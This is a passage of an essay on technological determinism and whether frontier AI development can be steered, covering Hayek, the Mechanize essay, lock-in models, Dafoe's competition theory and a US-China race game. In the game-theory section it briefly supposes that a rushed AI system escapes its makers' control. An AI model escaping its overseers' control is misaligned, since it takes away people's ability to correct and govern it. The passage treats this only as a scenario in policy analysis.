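Frontier AI doesn't fit this distinction neatly. Only a few companies train frontier models, so legislators who write a general rule for them will know exactly whom it affects. Each company is also what Hayek called an organisation, in which managers assign tasks according to a plan. Nobody may have planned the overall path of AI, but it results from the very large plans of these few companies.

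### Whether AI weakens Hayek's argument

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) asked whether an AI that absorbs huge amounts of data could allocate resources better than markets do, which Hayek argued planners could not. Acemoglu considers this a superficial objection to Hayek. He points out that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract grain, so the famine that killed about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s was not the result of miscalculation. A planner with excellent data would still hold dangerous power. Acemoglu adds that Hayek cared about how people create new information as they adapt to change, as well as how they process what they already have. Acemoglu had raised the same question online shortly before, and Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) replied that part of Hayek's case does not depend on computing power, because one merit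 of markets is how little their users need to know.

Acemoglu is more worried that AI will centralise information in private hands. He names Google and Microsoft, and imagines a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. He argues that if Hayek was right about the value of decentralisation, governments may now have to regulate to preserve it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned this worry into a model. They compare a business in which headquarters owns the local branches with one in which the local managers own them. Managers who own their branches have more reason to invest effort in them, while headquarters can coordinate the branches with each other. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could still obtain alone.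 If headquarters can acquire the managers' local knowledge but can process information about only K of N similar branches, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, if headquarters can keep track of five cafés, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 2.5 before central ownership is sure to win. If headquarters can keep track of all ten, a factor of about 1.25 is enough. AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can track, and turns knowledge that only the manager used to have into data that headquarters can copy. Mrs. Fields Cookies was an early example in the 1980s, when software at headquarters decided when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples.

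The cookie company was selling a product that already existed, and it had records of how many it sold. Someone planning a technological path needs to know about products that nobody has made yet, and sales records contain little about those. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger against a detailed plan for technology than against one for a chain of shops. But if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right that AI will concentrate decisions in fewer companies, it will become less accurate to say that nobody plans where technology goes.

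### The claim that the order of inventions is fixed

Hayek wrote that if people had not stumbled upon the price system, they might have developed an altogether different type of civilisation, so he did not think unplanned outcomes were inevitable. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take the opposite view in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that the "tech tree", a strategy-game term for a chart of which inventions make others possible, is "discovered, not forged". In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and way, whatever it chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor.

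The Mechanize argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before someone had learned to generate it. These dependencies are real, but they still allow inventions to arrive in many different orders. Suppose that three inventions lead one after another to the telescope, and three others to the electric lamp. There are 20 ways to order the six that respect both sequences. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, makes the same point about computer security in his reply, *Technocalvinism*. He sees no reason why people must invent tools for attack before tools for defence. His title compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already settled who will be saved.

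Barnett and colleagues therefore need evidence that people tend to take the same route even when other routes are open. They cite simultaneous invention and the convergence of isolated civilisations.

### How often people invent the same thing twice

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the same patent office. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

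In AI, for example, they estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

For major inventions, other writers largely agree with them. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, reports that almost all of the hundreds of significant technologies in published surveys had two or more independent inventors at about the same time. Brian Potter reached a similar conclusion in an essay excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025). He thinks many inventions are fairly obvious once the ingredients exist. When people began to understand electricity, many thought of using it to send signals. A serious problem such as rusting steel also attracts many people, who search among the same available materials.

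A list of double inventions cannot show how common they are, however, because nobody lists the things that only one person thought of. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that try to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy infers that the risk of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists register nearly every protein structure they solve in one database, where 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one team working on them independently. The United States patent office settled only 1,329 disputes between rival inventors from 1998 to 2014, equal to about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

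Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. For an idea important enough to raise the yearly chance to 10 per cent, that falls to 12 per cent. There is good evidence that important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the trunk of human knowledge is fairly robust but the branches and twigs are not. He thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

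Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a similar pattern among 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier paper as the work that others cite. If several papers displaced the same predecessor, they counted them as multiple discoveries. Merton's followers had modelled discovery as independent tries with the same small chance of success, which would make large clusters of multiple discoveries very rare. Li and colleagues found far more large clusters than that model predicts, and the older historical lists contain them too.

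Li and colleagues define multiple discovery broadly enough to include the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who both reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of proof in the 1930s. The broad definition matters because their approaches differed. Church used a notation for functions, and Turing used an imaginary machine. Li and colleagues write that we could have lived in a world where Church's framework dominated. They regard the breakthrough as inevitable but think that funding and infrastructure influence how and when it happens. In saying so, they concede a good deal to people who want to steer technology.

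Simultaneous invention also shows less than Barnett and colleagues infer from it. The race between Bell and Gray is excellent evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell. But both men lived in the same country, under the same laws, and wanted the same patent, so the race does not show that the telephone was independent of their society.

### Wheels without carts

Isolated societies are a better test, since they did not share laws and customs. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what both had: irrigation, streets in a grid, the number zero, dyed cotton, currency, monarchs and tax officials. They infer that societies facing the same problem often have only one efficient way to solve it. They also say that different civilisations developed the wheel independently.

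Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya paved raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians say this was because they lacked suitable animals to pull them. Drago is not persuaded, because people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs.

The lack of draught animals may explain more than Drago allows, since a handcart is not much better than a porter on a mountain path. Whichever explanation is right, the case shows that a society can invent something without making much use of it. Mesoamericans did invent the wheel, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but it had almost none of the effects there that it had in Europe and Asia.

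Drago has two objections to the argument that the wheel won in the end because Mexico City is full of cars today: an argument with no time limit cannot be wrong, and the wheel spread to Mexican roads from elsewhere, not because Mexicans built their own carts. Even when separate civilisations converged, they did so at very different times. Writing, for example, appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it did in Mesoamerica.

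Clancy describes two shorter separations that allow a cleaner comparison because the scientists on both sides started from the same knowledge. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent. The two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for twenty years, and after the border opened he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. Clancy notes, though, that the opening had no obvious large effect on the overall quality of mathematics. Perhaps both sides had already found the most important results.

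### Form, order and timing

The evidence supports a modest version of the Mechanize claim. If many people can see that an invention would be valuable, and its ingredients are available, somebody will probably make it before long, so one inventor's refusal is unlikely to matter much.

None of this determines the form, order or timing of a path. The railway shows how much the form can vary. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Autonomy or Empire*, the Russian state built lines outwards from St Petersburg and Moscow to move troops and hold its provinces. American lines ran westward, funded by private capital, subsidies and land grants, and produced companies that could set freight rates for whole regions. A farmer sending grain to market dealt with a very different institution in each country.

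Barnett and colleagues need the stronger version, because their essay is about the form AI will take. They argue that people have no real choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them, since replacement will be more competitive in the long run. The history of aluminium and the telephone suggests at most that somebody will build AI systems able to replace workers. That does not establish their claim, because it leaves open how many years of assistance will come first and which jobs such systems will legally be allowed to do. Barnett and colleagues allow that delay and regulation may be possible, and their word "roughly" leaves room for large differences.

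### How an early lead can decide a path

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives a reason to doubt that competition always leads to the same outcome. It studies people who choose, one after another, between two technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway gains from using the same gauge as the lines it connects with.

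Suppose half of the users prefer technology A by 10 units and the other half prefer technology B by 10 units. Each user also gains 2 units from choosing the leading technology for each adopter in its lead. If A leads by three, someone who prefers B would gain 6 units from A's popularity, which is less than their 10-unit preference for B. Once A leads by more than five, the gain exceeds 10 and that person chooses A.

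Until then everyone follows their own taste, and A's lead goes up or down by one depending on which kind of user comes next. If both kinds are equally likely, one technology eventually gets six ahead, after 36 users on average. From then on everyone chooses it, whatever their own taste, so its lead keeps growing. This is lock-in, a state in which an early lead makes a technology hard to displace, even by a better one.

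Even someone who knew everything about the users' tastes and both technologies could not have predicted the winner, because the gain from popularity makes the effects of early accidents permanent. Without that gain, the accidents would cancel out and each technology would end up with about half of the market.

It also makes an early push very powerful. If a government buys three units of A before anyone else has chosen, A needs a further net gain of three to win, while B needs nine, so A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Waiting makes it more expensive to change the outcome. When A is six ahead, it takes a payment of slightly more than 2 units to persuade a user who prefers B to choose B. When A is 100 ahead, it takes more than 190.

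Arthur found that sensible individual choices can lead to a worse overall result, even without chance. Suppose technology A is worth 8 units to its first user and one more for each earlier user, while technology B is worth 5 units and three more for each earlier user. The first person chooses A, which raises its value to the next, so everyone after them chooses it too. The twentieth user gets 27 units. If someone had paid the first two to choose B, the rest would have followed, and the twentieth user would have got 62.

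The model has limits. If the gain from popularity can never exceed 8 units, nobody in the first example gives up a preference worth 10, and both technologies survive. A company that owns the better technology also has a reason to pay the first users. Eric Schmidt, a former chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, says on the Santa Fe Institute's page about Arthur that Sun launched the programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas". An early lead may therefore result from a company's strategy, although nobody planned the market as a whole.

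### The dispute over QWERTY

IIASA presents the QWERTY keyboard as a case of lock-in, a layout that dominates although it is not the most efficient. The economic historian Paul David made this argument famous in 1985. Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David thought that a rival layout, designed by August Dvorak in the 1930s, was clearly faster. He cited United States Navy experiments in which the gains from switching typists to it covered the cost of retraining them within about ten days of full-time work.

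The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They found the Navy's comparison badly controlled and suspected that Dvorak, who stood to profit from his design, had been involved in it. They also cited a 1956 government test that found no advantage in retraining typists. They argued that large employers would have retrained their typists if doing so paid for itself in ten days.

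Their criticism is strong enough that nobody should rely on QWERTY as proof that markets get stuck with bad technologies. But they were disputing whether QWERTY is worse, which matters less to the question of whether paths are fixed. If the two layouts are about equally good, early events rather than efficiency determined which one won. That is a problem for the idea that each problem has one efficient solution. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably reply that keyboard layout is a minor detail and that their claim was about the main course of technology.

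### What "unplanned" leaves open

Even when nobody plans a path, people choose many of the rules that shape it. Bell and Gray were racing for a patent, and patents exist only because legislators decided to grant inventors a temporary monopoly. Legislators have also changed the terms. Until 2013, the United States gave a contested patent to whoever invented first, even if a rival had applied earlier.

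Such rules can affect what inventors do. Around 2000, the American patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. One study that Clancy reviews found that after this change, 5 to 15 per cent fewer later applications infringed on pending ones. Some inventors apparently learned that a rival had got there first and worked on something else. Nobody at the patent office had to know what they should work on instead, so the change is a good example of the general rules Hayek had in mind.

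Subsidies and company law work on a larger scale. American railways needed land grants and a legal form that let thousands of strangers pool their money. Limited liability helped by letting investors risk only what they had put in. A land grant to one line also gave it an early lead, in Arthur's terms.

Liability law could have a similar influence on AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that legislators have not yet written liability and insurance rules for AI systems, and that licensing laws for pilots, doctors and engineers may keep people in charge of some decisions. If a hospital has to pay for every mistake an unsupervised system makes, but pays less when a doctor has checked the result, it has a reason to buy systems that assist doctors. Barnett and colleagues may be right that replacement would win on cost alone, but costs depend partly on who pays for accidents.

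In Cowen's terms, Americans designed these laws one at a time and tolerated their combined effects. But they cannot revise other countries' laws, and a company that dislikes new American rules may be able to move abroad.

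## Whether competition forces the path

If a country limits a technology and a rival gains enough wealth or military strength by not doing so, the country may have to give up its limit or fall under the rival's influence. Cowen relies on this threat when he writes that waiting would bring a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. The threat is also the most plausible basis for technological determinism, the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. These views vary in strength, and only the strongest leave people no choice.

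### From the steam-mill to the bicycle

Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill brings one of industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner took this to mean both that technologies arrive in a fixed order and that each one imposes a certain kind of society.

Heilbroner accepted much of the first claim. He thought industrial technology develops in one main sequence, in which no society reaches the hydroelectric plant before mastering the steam-mill. He cited simultaneous invention as evidence, but his argument from manufacturing is stronger. Hero of Alexandria described a toy steam engine in antiquity, but a useful engine needed large, accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit one. It also needed capital and other industries that could adapt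 their products to it. These constraints explain why steam power could not have come much earlier, but they do not show that anyone had to build an engine once it became possible. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want such technology.

Heilbroner was more cautious about the second claim. A craftsman with a hand-mill could work at home and choose his hours, while a steam-powered factory needed workers who arrived together and managers who supervised them. But the Soviet Union used much the same machines as capitalist countries, so he suggested that Marx should have written of the industrial manager instead of the industrial capitalist. He called his position "soft determinism". He expected computers to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but would not say whether they would work for capitalists or commissars. He also thought that technology has the most power over societies that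 free technical change before they build agencies to guide it, which implies that its power could shrink.

The historian Thomas Hughes studied whole technological systems. In his history of electric power, the system includes banks, factories and power companies as well as generators. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his conclusion that social pressures and technical possibilities together decide how it develops. People can hold up such a system while it is young. Nervous small-town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for many years, according to American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*. A mature system is harder to redirect because engineers have careers in it, investors have money in it and laws are written around it. Hughes called this "technological momentum". It resembles lock-in, but lock-in can arise simply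 because customers want what other customers have, while momentum also comes from people who would lose their jobs or capital.

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker put more weight on people's choices. With Hughes, they urged scholars to treat inventions as "socially constructed". The New Atlantis (2015) explains this as meaning that institutions, politics and culture shape inventions, and inventions shape them in turn. Pinch and Bijker's best-known example is the bicycle. In the 1870s, athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while women and older riders feared it would throw them over the handlebars. Manufacturers tried many designs for these different customers before most of them settled on two wheels of similar size and a chain. Makers of the air-filled tyre first offered it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration,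 but they changed their minds about the tyre when riders using it began to beat them.

The history of the bicycle is good evidence that engineers alone did not determine its design. But the racers support the determinist's view, because although each was free to keep solid tyres, anyone who did would lose.

### Dafoe's mechanism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe built a theory on competitive pressure in a 2015 article on technological determinism. He thought critics used the term mainly to dismiss people, and proposed applying it to any claim that puts more weight on technology's independence from human wishes or on its power to shape society.

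In a February 2025 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe discussed several such claims. A mild one is that people build political aims into physical things, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards so that cavalry could reach rioters quickly. Another is Hughes's momentum. The political theorist Langdon Winner feared that societies drift from one unintended consequence to the next, guided by neither a plan nor a fixed logic. The French writer Jacques Ellul went furthest. He described people as making choices, but only under pressure to pick whatever works best.

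Dafoe notes that scholars who study workshops and meetings tend to find people making choices, while those who study change over centuries tend to find trends that nobody seems able to stop. He thinks both can be right. He imagines scientists who explain waves by wind and falling stones, and who laugh at a colleague for claiming that the water rises and falls with the moon. The colleague is right about the tides, even though he cannot yet explain how the moon moves water.

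Anyone who believes in large trends must explain how they come about, and Dafoe calls his explanation "military–economic adaptationism". In reply to historians who like to say that technology merely opens a door, he argues that competition "forces us through". Any group can ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, that group will sooner or later compete with the others for land, customers or allies. The others must then adopt the technology too, or they will lose resources to that group or be conquered by it. After enough time, most surviving societies use the technology, including many that never wanted it.

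Competition can influence a government even if no rival attacks, because the government can imagine a defeat and act to avoid it. Aircraft designers similarly test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than crash a plane to find out whether it fails. Allowing for this foresight makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. If a government buys battleships in peacetime, it may be responding to a threat or just to a belief in national greatness, and Dafoe admits that the two are hard to tell apart.

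He therefore looked for a society that had openly gone the other way, and chose Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government brought gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe exaggerates when he says that Japan lost the technology, since farmers kept matchlocks to protect their crops. But Japan did fall far behind Western armies. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

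Competition eventually overturned Japan's choice about technology, but the choice lasted two centuries, which is hardly a failure for the seven or eight generations who lived under it. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan and that a people on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom to choose.

Dafoe takes his other example from Hughes. British towns ran their own small power stations, which suited local democracy, until wartime costs made the arrangement too expensive. In the interview, Dafoe dated the change to the Second World War. His article dates it to the First, which fits better, because in 1926 Parliament created a board to build a national grid. War may have shown how expensive local power was, but legislators still had to decide what would replace it.

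Wiblin also doubted that a nuclear-armed Britain with friendly neighbours chooses its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks fear of falling behind a rival still influences governments. His mechanism is therefore strongest when a technology gives a large advantage and rivals can use it. It also requires somebody to go first, because no state is under pressure to copy a technology that every capable state has declined.

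Even where competition does force the outcome, it leaves much of the path open. Keller, who accepts the label "technodeterminist", compares technological development to the end of the British Empire in *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay. Keller thinks Britain was bound to lose America, India, Canada and Australia eventually. But America fought a war, Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, and India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and millions of refugees. How independence came would have mattered to the people who lived through it.

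### Two centuries of adoption

Milner and Solstad measured how strong competitive pressure usually is, which the cases of Japan and the British grid cannot show. Their *Technological Change and the International System* covers about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They note that most countries take nearly all their technology from abroad, usually against resistance at home. In their model, firms that would lose from a technology reward the government for blocking it, while consumers reward the government for allowing it. All of them suffer if the country loses a dispute with another state. When states are closer in strength, more disputes could go either way, so a little extra capability is worth more and the government has a stronger reason to overrule the firms.

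The researchers followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, and measured the yearly growth in units per person. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country. Otherwise, a country that sent fewer telegrams because it had telephones would have appeared technologically backward.

To measure competition they used an index of how concentrated power is among states:

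C = √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states and s is each state's share of the world's capabilities, averaged over total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has all the capabilities. Four states with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent would score about 0.26. If one state had 70 per cent and the others 10 each, the score would be 0.6. The actual index stayed between 0.22 and 0.42.

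Technologies spread faster when power was more evenly divided. If the index fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in use rose from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. At those rates, telephones per person would double in about 13 years instead of 17. The difference in growth was larger than those Milner and Solstad found for civil war, war between states or a comparable change towards democracy. It increased by about a fifth when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict with a neighbouring country.

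Sweden's railways show how the pressure can work. The Swedish parliament had refused to fund railways for more than a quarter of a century. One objection was that trains might spread cholera. Private attempts had also failed. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and although few Swedes expected an attack, it made Europe look much less safe. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay for main lines planned with defence in mind. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on railways.

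Foreign danger changed the outcome here by changing how legislators voted. They also decided that the state should build the main lines and that military needs should influence their routes, so this is a poor example of a path that nobody chose.

Milner and Solstad's main analysis has more than 82,000 observations, but every country has the same concentration figure in a given year, so the most important variable has fewer than 200 values. They got a similar estimate when they used only yearly world averages. They also found that past changes in concentration helped to predict later adoption, while past adoption did not help to predict concentration. This does not prove that concentration caused adoption, since something else could have affected both.

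A more serious problem with applying the result to frontier AI is that it concerns the spread of existing technologies. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the invention of their twenty technologies. They also warn that their theory may fit cutting-edge technology less well, such as the machines that make computer chips. A few powerful states may be able to agree to keep such technology to themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

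Finally, the results are about speed. By the same estimate, a rise of one standard deviation in concentration would slow growth to about 2.9 per cent a year but not stop it. That fits Dafoe's view that competition speeds up adoption, but it does not show that a country that refuses a technology will be conquered or forced to give in.

### A race between two states

Cowen's premise about China is that it would go ahead if the United States held back, and that the two countries could not agree to hold back together. A simple game shows what would make both claims true. Each government either holds back or races. The table gives the American result first and the Chinese result second, and higher numbers are better.

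| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose American officials expect China to hold back. The American officials get a payoff of 3 if they also hold back and 4 if they race, so they race. If they expect China to race, they get 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so they still race. Chinese officials face the same payoffs. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side gains by breaking it whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if it describes AI correctly, Cowen is right on both points.

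Now suppose a state that races can expect a penalty of 1.5. A lone racer gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. If both race, each gets −0.5, and either would do better by holding back and getting 0. Holding back is now each state's best choice whatever the other does.

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A penalty of 3 with an even chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 1.5. In this game it has to be greater than 1, so if inspectors caught only one violation in four, the expected penalty would fall to 0.75 and both sides would race again. Better inspection can therefore make up for weaker penalties, and vice versa, up to a point. Enforcement doesn't require a world government, because each state could threaten to cut off trade or resume its own programme. The threat to resume works only if the game goes on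 for long enough. With the numbers in the table and no other penalty, two states can sustain an agreement by each threatening to race permanently after any violation, provided the chance of another round is always at least one in three. If one round could give the winner a permanent lead, retaliation would come too late to deter a violation.

The game changes in another way if a lone racer gets only 2. That might happen because a rushed AI system escapes its makers' control, or because the loser steals the system or starts a war to stop it. Each side still prefers to race if the other races, since 1 is better than 0. But if the other holds back, each side now does better by holding back too, since 3 is better than 2. Both sides racing and both sides holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and what each side does depends on what it expects the other to do. If American officials think China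 will hold back with probability q, they can expect 3q from holding back and 1 + q from racing, so holding back is better for them if q is more than one half.

Which game the two countries are in depends on what each government believes a lone winner would gain, whether either could detect the other's secret training programme, and what would happen to a government caught running one. Cowen's post settles none of these questions. His agnosticism makes the first harder for him to answer, because he can't be confident that the first country to build a more powerful system would get a payoff of 4 rather than 2.

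### The China premise

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who answered Cowen's post line by line, objected to treating the race as settled. He wrote that people worried about AI had warned for decades against this way of thinking. Once each side is sure that the other will race, it has a reason to race too.

Mowshowitz also argued that even a real race would not make AI safer. He imagined, without endorsing the figures, a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies if America quickly builds an AI as capable as people, and 75 per cent if China does. America might then have reason to go first, but he thought it should do so "with heavy hearts" and without pretending the risk was close to zero.

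How much his first objection matters depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side races whatever it expects the other to do, so pessimism about China doesn't make a race more likely. If a lone racer gets only 2, pessimism can decide whether they race. An official who puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 40 per cent will race, and Chinese officials who see this will have less reason to hold back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the same mechanism in a bank run, where customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

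Chinese policy offers some support for Cowen. Jedlička notes that the state is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military ends. In August 2025 China's cabinet set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027. But the Chinese government is willing to restrict AI products. Since 2023 it has made companies submit many public chatbots for a security assessment, and it holds them responsible for what the chatbots write. In September 2026 Richard Hanania, in a newsletter post that Mechanize sponsored, asked why a government so ready to suppress possible harms was not already slowing AI research. As an example of that readiness, he mentioned the Chinese version of a video-game trailer, which blurred out smoking, dancing and cleavage.

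Chinese leaders may worry more about what chatbots tell citizens than about losing control of AI. Or they may worry about losing control, but not enough to accept falling behind the United States. China signed the declaration on AI risk at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of these steps required China to give up a more capable model, so they are weak evidence of what it would accept in a binding agreement.

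Chinese spending is also weak evidence about whether China would race if the United States held back. A state races when its rival does in both the prisoner's dilemma and the version where a lone racer gets only 2, and the United States has been racing the whole time. Telling the two games apart would require seeing what China does when it has good reason to believe that the United States is holding back. Cowen may be right that China would go ahead, but its behaviour so far is what one would expect either way.

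The failures that Cowen cited as evidence against an agreement on AI are poor comparisons. The World Trade Organization usually needs the consent of well over a hundred members, and in Ukraine two armies are fighting over territory. The few states able to build frontier AI might also fail to agree, but for a different reason, most likely that none would let the others inspect its data centres.

### Arguments about AI as arguments about history

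People who disagree about whether AI can be stopped often agree about what current systems can do. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that many of these disputes are about how technology has changed in the past. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, with "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the weak position in 2009, when he made his forecast conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible.

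The strong position rests on long-term trends. In the early twentieth century the historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal production was doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues more carefully. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but thinks the next one takes over and grows faster, so overall progress keeps accelerating. He traces this pattern back to the beginning of the universe. A sceptic can accept all his data points and still ask why these events belong on a single curve.

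The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge brought competition into the argument in 1993. He had already declared that a "Singularity", a point beyond which machine intelligence transforms human life, was inevitable. In a paper for NASA, he added that people would do anything to be the first to create superintelligent machines because they had so much to gain. Fisher and Severini point out that this belief itself creates pressure. A government has far more reason to hurry if it expects the first superintelligence to determine the future than if it expects nothing special from AI.

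They are right that no benchmark can settle whether history has a direction. But AI has improved greatly since they wrote in January 2025, and some of what sceptics then doubted has already happened, so part of the dispute was not about history. The race also raises the question of whether American inspectors could find a hidden data centre in China, or Chinese inspectors one in Texas, and knowing everything about Tokugawa Japan and the Swedish railways would not answer it.

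## Accelerationist arguments

Accelerationists want technological change to go faster, some for its benefits and others for the social upheaval it causes. They disagree about who, if anyone, controls technological change, and their politics range from revolutionary socialism to support for the free market. Someone who thinks competition will force AI on every country isn't necessarily an accelerationist, because they may wish it wouldn't.

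### Who is in control

The English philosopher Nick Land thinks nobody controls the path of technology. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he describes capitalism as a runaway feedback loop in which trade pays for industry, industry produces more to trade, and each round makes the next one bigger. Nothing in the loop corrects it the way a thermostat corrects an overheated room by turning the heating off. He thinks the loop has no purpose except its own growth, and calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master". He also argues that faster change leaves less time to decide about it, so by the time people agree that they must act, it is too late.

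Cowen's point about time is a serious one, since legislators often need years to pass a law. But how quickly governments act and how much time they have both depend partly on what people decide. Many governments closed schools and borders within weeks in March 2020, and AI companies could give legislators longer to act by waiting before training a larger model.

The left-wing theorists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek want rapid technological progress under society's control. In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published by Critical Legal Thinking, they argue that capitalism holds technology back by directing effort into patent wars and slightly better gadgets instead of shortening working hours. They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They argue that capitalism moves fast but only in profitable directions, and they want society to choose the direction.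 They therefore call for economic planning and define democracy by its goal of "collective self-mastery" more than by votes and assemblies.

Williams and Srnicek's model is Project Cybersyn, a computer system with which Chile's socialist government tried to coordinate factories in the early 1970s. A military coup ended the project in 1973, so it shows little about whether such planning can work. They accept that planners cannot predict exact results and would have to improvise. That only partly answers Hayek, because planners would still lack the knowledge that people gain by building and using a new technology.

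Land dismisses their programme because, he argues, anything that can sustain acceleration must by its nature be capital. This makes his claim true by definition. If a planned economy developed technology faster than a market economy, he could call the planned one capitalist.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates it to May 2022, when a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced it. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, tried to derive it from physics. They start with physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to absorb and use up more energy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of this tendency, and they want people to follow the "will of the universe" by helping it along. They think people can help or hinder growth but cannot direct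 it, and they expect top-down control to fail because no regulator can model anything as complex as a civilisation.

Jezos describes himself as a post-humanist and expects intelligence to move into non-biological forms. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What is up with e/acc* doubted that such ideas would attract many people. The commenter expected e/acc to draw its main support from those who fear an AI that serves the existing power structure more than they fear one that serves nobody.

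In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but insists that the machine works for us and that humans will always be "the masters of technology". In a June 2023 essay for a16z, the investment firm he co-founded, he called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". People can be obliged to do something only if they could also not do it, so Andreessen's position, unlike Land's, depends on people having a choice.

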